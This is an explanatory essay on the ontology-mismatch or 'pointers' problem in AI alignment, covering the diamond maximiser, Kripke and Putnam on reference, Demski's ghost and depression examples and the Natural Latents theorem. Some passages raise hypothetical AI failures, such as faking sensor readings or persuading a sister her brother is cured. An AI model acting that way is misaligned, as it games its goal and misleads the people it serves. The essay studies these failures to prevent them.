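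They could also show the machine labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes the ones labelled "diamond". This has the same problem as the birch example, since the causes of a picture include the stone, the light and the camera. Arbital also describes a stranger problem, which it credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If the machine can reason about distant superintelligences, it may conclude that one of them is probably simulating it. It would then judge that the most probable cause of its diamond pictures is whatever that superintelligence chose.

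A realistic machine would also need a model with several levels. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, so the machine would store the stone's size and crystal structure rather than a list of atoms. A function that counted type-6 objects would then find none. According to Arbital, the problem is therefore likely to arise long before a machine discovers new physics, because finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds is enough to cause it.

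A multi-level model might also help, because a goal stated in terms of chemistry could still make sense after a radical change in the machine's theory of the underlying physics. But according to Arbital, there was no known formal theory of probability for such models, even for a machine with infinite computing power.

### Hibbard's hidden variable

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that an agent learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from that model. The designer can't know in advance what the model will contain, so the designer writes a specification, which might be a verbal description or a set of pictures. Software then matches the specification to something in the learned model.

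Hibbard's first example has three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v. The agent has two sensors, which show s and v but not r. The value of r is always the value s had one step earlier. The next value of s follows from r and v by a fixed rule that fails 1 per cent of the time. The agent scores a point whenever its signal matches r, "the environment variable that is not observed". It can also override its sensors and make them show any values it chooses.

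The sensor readings usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two yes-or-no variables have only four joint states, so they can't explain the cycle, and the agent infers a third. The specification now matches r, and the agent gains nothing by faking the readings. With working sensors, the agent always knows the current r, because it saw s one step ago. If it blinds itself for one step, it can predict the next r with only 99 per cent confidence, and if it stays blind, its guesses eventually become no better than a coin toss.

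This is good evidence that an agent can pursue a latent variable and have a reason to keep its sensors accurate. But it has that reason only if it needs new information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from observing it. He also argues from examples and doesn't claim a general proof.

The difficult step for the diamond maximiser is matching the specification to its model, and Hibbard assumes that suitable algorithms exist for this. His specification works because exactly one variable is unobserved, but almost every variable in a realistic model is unobserved. He accepts that a specification may match nothing or several things, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good ones. They may know enough for his example, "John Smith is healthy", while the model still contains people. That knowledge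 helps less after the model changes, when someone has to decide which of the new structures is John Smith.

### Asking the programmers

When a specification has several matches, the machine could treat each as possibly correct and maximise an average across them. The preferred approach on Arbital is for it to ask a programmer, especially if the matches lead to different plans. The programmer could then set w for carbon-14 directly, without having to justify a figure like the 0.496 in de Blanc's corridor example.

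But the machine also has to know who its programmers are. If its goal system defines them as things made of carbon atoms, it may fail to identify them once it discovers quantum fields. A commenter under Arbital's article replied that no sensible designer would define programmers that way. A machine that had learned to recognise them from its perceptions could still do so after its theory of physics changed, just as people still recognised their friends after the discovery of the nucleus. On this view, the problem arises only because diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand.

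The commenter is right that AIXI-atomic fails because of a hand-written format. But a machine that learns from perception has the same problem as the bridge-building machine, because it might mistake anything that looks and sounds like a programmer for one. The carbon-14 problem also remains without hand-written definitions, since a machine that had learned about diamonds from thousands of examples would still have to decide whether to count carbon-14. The commenter accepted that there seems to be a real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, and objected mainly to this way of describing it.

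### If heat were valuable

In the Arbital essay *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what an agent should do once it learns that something it values has parts. He imagines a species that values warmth in the world for its own sake, whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair because they think this means the universe contains no heat, only moving particles. Others conclude that heat was moving particles all along and that a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

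Yudkowsky recommends the second response. His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y should by default inherit X's value. AIXI-atomic behaves like the despairing members of the species, because it values only carbon that is fundamental. According to Arbital, people who feel that a world of atoms has no room for love or free will show the same pattern.

The default leaves difficult cases open. If the species had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, it would learn that peppers and fireplaces are hot in different ways. It could value both kinds of heat or change its mind about one. Someone might also have believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid makes warmth good. Yudkowsky would have them go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attach those to moving particles, rather than search for the nearest real fluid. The diamond maximiser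 has no earlier feelings to go back to, so its designers would have to supply them.

Yudkowsky presents the rule as a norm rather than a procedure. He admits that an agent that has stopped caring about heat is as consistent as one that values moving particles, so his argument can persuade only someone still undecided and would not persuade AIXI-atomic. A machine with a new model also has to discover that X consists of Y before it can apply the rule.

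### Gold before chemistry

People valued gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of protons, and the discovery that gold is the element with atomic number 79 didn't make them doubt what they had been valuing. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1972), explains this by how the word "gold" got its reference. He imagines people pointing at some samples and using "gold" for the substance that nearly all the samples are made of. They could be wrong about that substance's properties. If we learned that gold was actually blue and an optical illusion had made it look yellow, we would say that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't, because it is a different substance from the samples.

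Putnam (1975) makes a similar argument about water in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the liquids apart, a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth might have had all the same thoughts about "water". But the first man's word referred to H₂O and the second's to XYZ, because those were the liquids around them.

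If Putnam is right, two people can have identical world models whose variables refer to different things. The conversion t from the world to a person's concepts then depends on both the person's model and the samples that the person and their community have dealt with.

This account gives the diamond maximiser a better goal. Its designers could point to a box of stones and define diamond as the substance that nearly all of them are made of, without committing to any theory of atoms. The goal might even still work under the giant computer hypothesis. In that case, the stones in the box and any diamonds the machine makes from graphite are the same kind of data in the computer's memory, so the machine would still have a reason to make diamonds.

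The machine would first have to find the box in its new model, and neither Kripke nor Putnam offers a procedure for that. It would also need to know what counts as the same substance. Putnam says that discovering this can take any amount of scientific research, and that later research can overturn the answer.

Samples alone don't settle which kind the designers mean, either. The stones are all diamond, but they are also all carbon and all gems. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, describes an answer by the philosophers Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, who add a set of *foils*, things the word does not apply to. The word then refers to whatever inner constitution helps cause the typical properties of every sample and is absent from every foil. Graphite is also carbon, so including it among the foils rules out "carbon" as the meaning. This resembles training a machine on labelled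 examples, and designers might be able to turn it into a procedure if they could see the causes in the machine's model.

It also assumes that there is a suitable inner constitution to find. *Water is not H2O* questions the common assumption that everyday kinds correspond neatly to scientific ones, and gemstones provide counterexamples. Chinese craftsmen used the word "jade" for the mineral nephrite before they encountered jadeite, a similar stone with a different microstructure. After some debate, people extended the word to jadeite, according to Metapsychology's review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* by the philosopher Joseph LaPorte. LaPorte argues that not extending the word would have been just as correct.

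Schloeder argues that the same is true of the chemical elements, the standard examples for Kripke's theory. He concludes from the discovery of isotopes that the earlier use of an element's name could leave open whether it applied to a newly discovered variety. Kripke himself allows that "gold" is as vague as "same kind" is, though he thinks this seldom matters in practice. It could matter for a diamond maximiser. Mined diamonds consist of carbon-12 and about 1 per cent carbon-13, with almost no carbon-14, so even after a perfect analysis of every stone in the box, the designers would still have to choose whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count.

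## Ghosts and depression

Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The diamond maximiser's designers could point to a box of stones, but this person has no examples to point to.

One reader of his post wasn't very worried, and thought an AI that shared the mistaken belief in ghosts would waste some time and energy, just as people do. That may underestimate the waste, because a village that burns incense every evening loses very little, while a powerful AI could spend a large part of an economy on the dead. Another reader proposed that the AI do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real, relying only on the person's own beliefs about how ghosts work. A third saw no crisis, since even someone who is sure ghosts don't exist can want them to be happy if they do.

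Demski starts from something like the third view in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, and then makes the example harder in stages.

### No ghosts, no problem

If there are no ghosts, nobody is there to be happy or sad, and the wish makes no demands. Write the person's utility as one term for the living and one for the dead, where the second is zero if ghosts don't exist. For a machine that gives ghosts a probability q, the expected utility of an action a is

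E[u | do(a)] = E[f(living) | do(a)] + q · E[g(ghosts) | do(a), ghosts exist]

Suppose a day spent tending a shrine takes 1 unit of value from the living and would give the ghosts 50. If q is one in a thousand, the day's expected value is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so the machine does something useful for the living instead.

This works because of the first term. AIXI-atomic, whose utility depended only on fundamental carbon, had no such term, so it acted entirely on a theory to which it gave a very low probability. If a person valued only the happiness of ghosts, the machine would likewise tend the shrine every day because of that one-in-a-thousand chance.

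### Ancestors who approve of honesty

Demski's second version is somewhat closer to that case. A man and almost everyone he knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors. He cites the ancestors' wishes to explain why people should be honest, work hard, and not murder their relatives. If he learns that there are no ancestors to please, he loses his stated reason for nearly everything.

Even so, Demski thinks this need not be a problem for an AI that understands the man well. The man's beliefs may already include how he would take the news. Perhaps he would grieve for a month and then carry on telling the truth. In that case he can judge situations where ghosts don't exist, even though he would never describe his values that way to a stranger. His utility function assigns a value to those situations, and the AI only needs to infer it well enough.

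Demski then changes the example again so that the man wouldn't know what to do. His beliefs would stop making sense. He would eventually find something else to believe and do, but today he doesn't trust that the result would be any good. An AI might predict his reaction perfectly, but he doesn't want it to treat that reaction as showing what he really valued. He wants to know how he would respond if he were wiser.

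Demski describes three ways he might go.

| Reaction | What he keeps | What he gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the explanations only | Honesty, family duty and most of the rest | The ghosts |
| Drop everything the ghosts explained | Physical pleasure, beauty, dancing outside ceremonies | Most of his attachment to truth, life, family and hard work |
| Sort through his values one by one | What he would have come to value anyway | What the belief in ghosts had distorted |

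The last of these sounds the most sensible, but it relies on what he would have valued if he had never believed in ghosts, which may have no definite answer. That depends on what he would have believed instead and who would have brought him up. If the ancestors required eldest sons to stay on the farm, he might be glad to be rid of the duty, or he might have grown to love the farm. Demski says the man needs philosophical help to work out how to update, and calls this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

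### Motives that don't depend on ghosts

A commenter under Demski's post, probably Alex Turner, uses shard theory to give a reason to expect less upheaval. On this account, only a few of the man's shards take the ghost variable as an input. When he learns the truth, the variable switches to "false", and the shard that makes him protect his family still influences him as before. One can contrive a mind in which most values depend on a single variable that learning will remove, but the commenter isn't very worried about this.

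The reply separates what moves a person from the reasons he gives when asked, and it is probably right about most people and their children. It is less convincing about burdensome duties that the belief did support, such as giving a third of the harvest to the shrine. The man also wants to know what he should do, and the reply only predicts what he will do. A desire for revenge doesn't depend on believing in ghosts, but fear of his grandfather's angry ghost may have been all that restrained it. If learning that there are no ghosts removes the fear and leaves the desire, he is left with motives he would not have chosen to keep.

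Charlie Steiner, the critic of fixed and precise values, thought Demski didn't need to make the ghosts so important, because a trivial act such as lighting incense for them raises the question just as well. A person may light incense for the ghosts, to fit in with the neighbours, or because he likes it, so it is less obvious than it first seems that an AI shouldn't light incense if there are no ghosts. Steiner argued that since there are no ghosts, the behaviour must have other explanations, and some of these may be at least a little like values, whatever the written tradition says about its purpose.

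That inference is hasty, because a false belief can explain an action by itself, as when the birch's owner waters a tree that has a fungus. The man's belief in ghosts can bring him to the shrine each evening even if there are no ghosts. Steiner is right, though, that the explanations may all be partly true and that we can't tell from the man's past behaviour how much each one contributes. An observer would learn more by seeing whether he lights incense when he is alone, or after he has stopped believing in ghosts.

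Steiner also objected to the picture of an AI that knows precisely how the man's values would update. Demski described careful reflection as something special that people need when an important belief collapses. Steiner thought such reflection was normal and only occasionally produced precise values.

### The happiness of neighbours

Demski explained under Wentworth's post that the main concern behind the ghost example is that almost none of the things people value are "real" in a reductionist sense, so an AI could predict the world accurately using very different concepts. Another comment, probably by Steven Byrnes, took an example from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whose book *Rethinking Consciousness* Byrnes has reviewed. People see white light as pure, but it is a mixture of wavelengths, and nothing in the physical world corresponds to pure whiteness. Graziano argues that the same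 is true of the idea of conscious experience. If he is right, a neighbour's happiness, like a ghost's, may not exist in the form people imagine.

One reader replied that tables and happiness don't need to be real in the reductionist's sense for him to want more of them. He said the AI should find out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways those people would endorse on reflection, and then use them. Demski agreed, and said his worry was about designs that don't do this.

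### One hidden cause or many linked symptoms

Demski also uses the example of depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that makes a person sleep badly, feel tired and lose interest in things. He notes that many psychologists instead think of it as a set of problems that reinforce one another. Denny Borsboom sets out a theory of this kind in *A Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (2017). In such a theory, no single hidden condition causes all the symptoms. For example, worry keeps a man awake, lack of sleep makes him tired, tiredness makes him fall behind at work, and falling behind gives him more to worry about.

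Two symptoms are enough to show how alike the two views can look. In the hidden-cause model, one person in five is depressed. Depressed people sleep badly with probability 0.8 and are tired with probability 0.8, and for everyone else both figures are 0.1. Among people who sleep badly, the share who are tired is then

(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.136 / 0.24 = 0.57

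and among people who sleep well it is 0.14. The rival model has no hidden variable, only an arrow from bad sleep to tiredness, with those same two figures as its probabilities. The models agree about every survey that anyone could carry out on sleep and tiredness. They disagree about treatment.

| | Hidden cause | Linked symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Tired, among people who sleep badly | 57% | 57% |
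| Tired, among people who sleep well | 14% | 14% |
| Tired, if a pill makes everyone sleep well | 24% | 14% |

If a hidden condition causes both symptoms, the pill hides one symptom without treating the condition, just as painting the birch's leaves green would not treat the tree. As many people would be tired as before.

Demski says that a person can treat the hidden variable either as a convenient tool for prediction or as something that exists. Someone who thinks it exists believes in an extra fact that could logically vary while all the symptoms stayed the same. In the hidden-cause model above, about 1.2 per cent of the people who sleep well and aren't tired are depressed. That statement has no meaning in the linked model, because there is no further fact once the symptoms are known.

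The difference doesn't matter much until people care about the variable itself, rather than only using it to predict. A woman who wants her brother to be free of depression, and who means the hidden condition rather than its symptoms, won't be satisfied to hear that he sleeps well. But her brain may have formed the variable only because it was an efficient way to store some correlations.

### Two bad ways to help her

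Demski then supposes that the linked view has too many parts for people to grasp, but that an AI can grasp it. The AI knows in detail how each of the brother's symptoms affects the others. It should be able to help him far better than his sister could, but its model has no variable for depression.

It could adopt the goal of convincing her that he is cured. This is the forced smile again, which Demski describes as how a machine fails when it tries to influence a hidden variable it doesn't share. Or it could set its own knowledge aside and work with her model. In that model sleeping pills only treat a sign, so it would give up on them and the brother would stay tired.

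Wentworth proposes treating the two ontologies as two languages, finding the most faithful translation between them, and having the AI serve the translated values. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right. There may be no good translation, and in that case he would like the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He would prefer this behavior to follow from the goal's definition, without an extra rule. He also sees no strong reason why the sister, from her own point of view, should want a translation.

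### Tracking by human lights

The sister can watch the AI and form beliefs about how well it understands depression. Demski builds on this by proposing that an AI should pursue people's values using models that those people believe track the things they care about. The AI doesn't need to share the sister's model, but in her model, its estimate of her brother's condition should be strongly and robustly correlated with his true condition.

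The correlation must be with the truth as she conceives it, not with her opinion. Suppose she thinks she judges her brother's condition correctly 70 per cent of the time, and that one machine is right 90 per cent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to hers. A second machine has learned to give whatever answer she would give.

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| How often it agrees with her | 66% | 100% |
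| How often it is right, by her reckoning | 90% | 70% |

The first figure is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3. Designers who rewarded agreement would select the second machine, which gives her no information. By her own standards, she should prefer the first, even though it contradicts her about a third of the time.

Nobody can measure that 90 per cent directly, because nobody observes the hidden condition. But people sometimes trust others' judgement above their own. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who is also a research psychologist, has sound views on the philosophy of mind and of science, and has just won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better drugs and therapies. Most people would trust her over themselves to say how depressed someone is. They might do so without understanding the theory, and even if the theory contained no such thing as depression.

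This standard needs support in the case of the ghost believer, who may be convinced that the village medium reads the ancestors' moods correctly 95 times out of 100. He would then think that an AI that copied the medium tracked the ghosts very well. Demski accepts that judgements about tracking are subjective. Since hidden variables may not objectively exist, he thinks it is up to people to say what would count as a more accurate model of one. But he means what they would say under their own standards for good reasoning, and a believer who applied those standards carefully might decide that the medium tracks nothing.

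Demski adds that an AI might not need to track such variables, and could instead follow whatever policy people expect to turn out well. He also allows the AI to translate people's wishes about "depression" into terms of sleep, worry and work, provided it concludes, by their own standards, that they would be better off without that variable.

### A converter that reports errors

De Blanc's search for a map between two corridors always returns the best map it can find, so it can fail without reporting an error. A function that converts text into numbers would have the same fault if it returned 0 for the word "seven" instead of returning 7 or reporting an error.

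Wentworth replied to Demski that he wanted the other sort of method. He thinks there is probably a general way to find correspondences between models, as long as it is allowed to report an error when none exists, as it would for ghosts. If he is right about how minds form abstractions, errors would be fairly rare, perhaps even with AI systems built using today's methods. He thinks such a tool would greatly improve the chances that alignment goes well.

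Depression is a harder case for the converter. The linked model contains no hidden cause, but it contains close substitutes. One is the state in which the symptoms keep each other going. Another is the strength of the links, which makes a person liable to fall into that state. If a man feels fine this month but one bad week would put him back in bed, he has recovered by the first definition but is still ill by the second.

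### A detective with one detail wrong

Philosophers of science faced a similar question about the terms of theories that turn out to be slightly false. David Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), compares a theory to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill the victim, and describes what each did. The letters name whichever three people did those things. But he gets one small detail wrong, saying that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37. Taken strictly, the story is true of nobody. Lewis holds that "Y" should still name the person who fits the corrected story.

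His rule is that theoretical terms name whatever comes closest to making the theory true, provided it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close. Otherwise, the terms name nothing.

The ghosts fail the first condition. The ancestors' reputation outlasts them, and people can honour or damage it, but it doesn't watch anyone or feel pleased. Depression may fail the second condition, because the entrenched state and the strong links each fit part of what people say about it. Lewis's rule, used as a converter, would then return an error in both cases.

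For the sister, that would be a waste. She would be glad to see her brother's symptoms lift and glad to see the links weaken, and some treatments may do both. Wentworth handles gaps in people's preferences with a committee of utility functions that must all agree. The same method would work here, with one member for each candidate referent of "depression", though it would not work for "ghosts", which has no candidate referent. A treatment that improves matters on both readings is better, and the AI has to ask the sister only when the readings favour different treatments.

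What counts as "near enough" also depends on why someone is asking. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls in order to decide whether to eat meat. A helpful person could explain at length that souls aren't what matters, then discuss which creatures have moral status and what makes their lives go well. Or they could answer yes or no to the question the altruist meant to ask, and leave the explanation for later.

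The altruist probably believes that a soul is immaterial, that it survives death, and that it is what makes a creature's suffering count. An animal's capacity to suffer fits only the last of these beliefs, so it is a poor candidate for the meaning of "soul" if candidates are scored by how many beliefs they fit. But only the last belief matters when he is deciding whether to eat an animal. If he were asking because he hoped to meet his dog in heaven, the first two would matter instead. A converter that scored candidates without taking the purpose as an input would give the same answer in both cases.

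Lewis later applied this way of thinking to value itself. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he allowed that there may be nothing that meets every condition people put on values, but that something may come close enough to earn the name loosely. He thought that whether to use the strict or the loose sense was mostly a matter of temperament. But an AI deciding whether to keep serving a wish would act differently depending on which sense it used.

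### Whose prior should the AI use?

Demski also disagrees with the translation picture about beliefs. He uses the blue-cheese moon example to argue that an AI should adopt a person's prior along with her utility function. He considers learning the prior as much a part of alignment as learning the values.

For an ideal reasoner, this follows from her own expected utility. Let e stand for the evidence the AI will see and a(e) for what it does in response. Before any of this happens, she values the AI's plan at

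Σₑ P(e) · Σₓ P(x | e, do(a(e))) · u(x)

where every probability is hers. The plan is best if, for each e, the AI takes the action that makes the inner sum largest, and the inner sum uses her prior updated on e. An AI with other beliefs might happen to choose the same actions. By her reckoning it can never choose better ones.

Readers had disliked an earlier version of this idea, which Demski published in 2018. Many of them thought that an AI should pursue human values using its own, better beliefs. One would have had it do so but ask for clarification whenever its plans strayed too far from what people would approve. Part of the resistance comes from confusing a prior with an opinion. The birch's owner is 80 per cent sure that her tree is thirsty and 20 per cent sure that it has a fungus, and she believes that a certain soil test is right 95 per cent of the time. Without the test, the best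 plan is to water the tree, which saves it with probability 0.8. If the AI runs the test and finds a fungus, then on *her* prior the chance of a fungus is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 = 0.83

and the AI drains the soil, although she still thinks the tree needs water. Following the test saves the tree with probability 0.76 + 0.19, or 0.95.

The soil test also illustrates Kosoy's explanation of how an AI with the same prior could outperform the person, which is that the AI has channels the person lacks. One of these channels can be a programmable computer, so the explanation also covers the cleverness people expect of a capable AI, not just better equipment. If the AI replaced the soil test with a simulation of the tree's roots that took ten billion steps, the output would be as new to the woman as the test result. On this view, thinking for longer is a special case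 of observing more, though the prior has to include some beliefs about how a program's output relates to the birch.

Extra equipment doesn't help if the prior is dogmatic. Suppose a believer puts the odds on ghosts at 999 to 1 and thinks a séance is ten times as likely to fail if ghosts don't exist. Six independent failures bring the odds down to about 1 to 1,000. If he had started with a probability of exactly 1, six thousand failures would change nothing, and an AI that inherited his prior would tend the shrine forever. It would also inherit every ordinary human confusion, which is why Demski specified the prior that people endorse on reflection. People constantly find that things they valued aren't part of the real world, and they have views about good and bad ways to cope with this, which an AI should learn and follow.

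This only partly helps the man in Demski's last ghost example, because he no longer trusts his own reflection. He could endorse a procedure, such as talking for a year with people who have lost the same belief, without trusting its result in advance. But somebody has to choose the procedure, and people raised to believe in the ancestors may choose differently from people who weren't. Demski doesn't claim to have a formal account of the standards he is relying on.

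### How often translation fails

Wentworth especially liked Demski's phrase about models that track what people care about according to human beliefs, and said he had ended up at a similar point. He thinks people have to use this approach at some level to avoid the type error. He concedes that there is no obviously correct way to handle the cases where his converter reports an error, and that a first-best solution needs the philosophical tools Demski is asking for. For a decent start, he would settle for a working converter, partly ordered preferences, some account of uncertainty about logic, and an AI that interprets what people tell it in light of why they would say it. He thinks that would probably be enough for an AI that began roughly right to keep improving.

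They still disagree about how much translation can do. Demski doubts that anyone can just devise a general way to match up models, or that anyone needs to. Wentworth expects a general method to succeed for most of what people value, and in later work he looks for conditions that would guarantee a translation. If he is right, ghosts are a rare exception, and the AI has to consult people's standards for changing their minds only when the converter reports an error. Otherwise, much of what people care about is at least as hard to translate as depression, and the AI will need those standards in nearly every case.

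## The temperature of a gas and the bias of a coin

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a match between two models must exist for one class of latent variables, called natural latents.

Good predictions alone don't guarantee a match. Wentworth and Lorell cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularized the point that two theories can make the same testable predictions while having radically different internal structures. The two observers who disagreed about the neighbour's smile were in this position. The theorem identifies the variables for which such a mismatch can't happen.

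### Two conditions

Suppose a sealed flask of gas has stood long enough to reach the same temperature throughout. Let X₁ be the position and velocity of every molecule in a small region on the left, and let X₂ be the same for a region on the right. Fast molecules on the left are a sign of fast molecules on the right, and a good model of the flask has to explain why.

A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is fixed:

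P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows a gas's temperature learns nothing more about its right region by observing the left, because collisions quickly scramble every other detail.

A variable is *redundant* if either region alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature passes this test too, at least approximately, since a thermometer on either side would give the same reading. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. Other facts about the gas meet only one.

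| Variable | Mediates | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature, plus the position of one molecule on the left | Yes | No |
| Whether the gas is warmer than 20 °C | No | Yes |

A natural latent contains everything that the two parts share and nothing else. The second variable fails because it includes a detail that the right region carries no information about. The third fails because it omits how much warmer the gas is, which the two regions also share.

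The natural latent can depend on which parts of a system are considered. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical introduction, gives the example of two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. Once they settle, they have the same pressure but may have different temperatures, so pressure is the natural latent between them. The natural latent between two regions of the same piston also includes temperature.

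Three flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no natural latent. The bias mediates between the flips, but nobody can work it out from one flip. Two batches of 500 flips do have an approximate natural latent, because either batch gives a good estimate of the bias. Kinds of animal are similar. One dog may have three legs, so nobody can learn what dogs are generally like from a single dog, but a random group of a thousand dogs gives a good estimate.

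### The proof

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Intuitively, any information found in both X₁ and X₂ must have passed through Λ.

When both conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. Fix a value of Λ and let v be any value that Λ′ might take. Since Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂),

P(Λ′ = v | Λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | Λ)

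Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the right-hand side is the product of two probabilities. Each of them is the probability that Λ′ equals v, which gives

P(Λ′ = v | Λ) = P(Λ′ = v | Λ)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once Λ is fixed, each value of Λ′ is either certain or impossible. Λ therefore determines Λ′.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob have different models. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between them. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it:

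Λᴬ = t(Λᴮ)

Like de Blanc's φ, t converts between two models. If Alice's utility depends only on her natural latent, u(t(Λᴮ)) computes that utility from Bob's latent. If Bob's latent is also natural, the conversion works in both directions, and the two variables carry the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, and he could use X₁ itself. Once X₁ is fixed, it can't vary with X₂, so it trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ for Bob to compute it. But Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. A latent that fails it may still translate into Bob's model, but Alice can't be sure that it will.

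The result is unsurprising if Bob tracks every molecule, since he could then calculate the temperature. But even if his model is crude, the temperature must be recoverable from whatever he uses to explain why the two regions are alike.

### Carbon again

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. The diamond maximiser's designers, who knew about atoms but not nuclei, could have applied it to carbon. Let X₁ and X₂ be the bonds that one atom forms in two separate experiments. They have the atom's element in common. If a later theory makes the same predictions about bonds, whatever that theory uses to explain why the atom behaved similarly in both experiments must determine the element. Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bond as carbon-12, so it counts as carbon, and its weight w in the utility function is 1.

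The theorem wouldn't apply if the designers weighed atoms, because the old and new theories predict different weights. It doesn't apply to De Blanc's two corridors either, because the models give different numbers of steps from one end to the other. The theorem therefore covers an ontological shift only where the old predictions were right, and the designers still have to decide which experiments capture what they care about.

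### How much error is too much?

Few latents are exactly natural. Unless Λ is constant, the equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) makes some combinations of X₁ and X₂ impossible, and real measurements rarely rule out anything completely. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow errors, which they measure in bits. The *entropy* H(Λ′ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows X, and the result of an unseen fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain given either part, and Λ mediates with an error of ε_med, then

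H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She starts out thinking every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median is almost redundant, because both batches nearly always have the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

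This figure can be checked roughly. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That has a prior probability of 0.06, and the doubt is then about 1 bit, which averages to about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

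The bound is much less useful when each part is noisy. Suppose the birch is as likely as not to have a fungus, and two soil tests are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The fungus is a fair bit B that mediates exactly between the results. After either test, the remaining uncertainty about B is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits

The bound is then 0.57 bits, more than half of B's initial 1 bit of uncertainty. A machine could explain the two results with a quite different variable, and the theorem would not guarantee that this variable contains even half of the information about the fungus.

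More data in each part improves this quickly. If X₁ and X₂ are each a batch of five such tests, either batch alone leaves an average of 0.007 bits of uncertainty, and the bound falls to 0.014. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way because their bound worsens as the number of parts grows.

In the two-symptom example, depression is far from natural, because knowing how someone sleeps reduces the uncertainty about whether they have it only from 0.72 bits to 0.45. The rival model uses sleep itself to explain tiredness, just as Bob does when he takes X₁ as his latent. The converse of the theorem explains why the sister's variable need not appear in the AI's model. If depression clearly affected many symptoms, so that either half of them was enough for a diagnosis, any model that explained the connection between the halves would have to include it.

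Some latents also contain randomness of their own, like a temperature with a random number attached. Wentworth and Lorell call these *stochastic*. An earlier version of their paper used stochastic latents, but its guarantees were less satisfying. They then thought they had proved that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. In the forum version of the paper, *Natural latents*, they report that this proof had a fatal flaw. A new proof appeared about a year later.

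### A cable that may be broken

The theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy but assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that this assumption matters.

In their example, a cable carries a message of a million random bits. X₁ is the input and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, which would mean X₂ = X₁. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs random bits unrelated to the message. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

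Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure, which is tiny compared with the length of the message. Evidence as surprising as fifty heads in a row would bring either of them to even odds. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but they differ by a million bits.

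Wentworth and Lorell found a partial remedy. They construct a latent by *resampling*, which means drawing a new value for each part from its probabilities given the other parts. In the cable example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still contain different amounts of information, but Alice and Bob agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value of the latent implies about the cable. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a similar general bound, though they call it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

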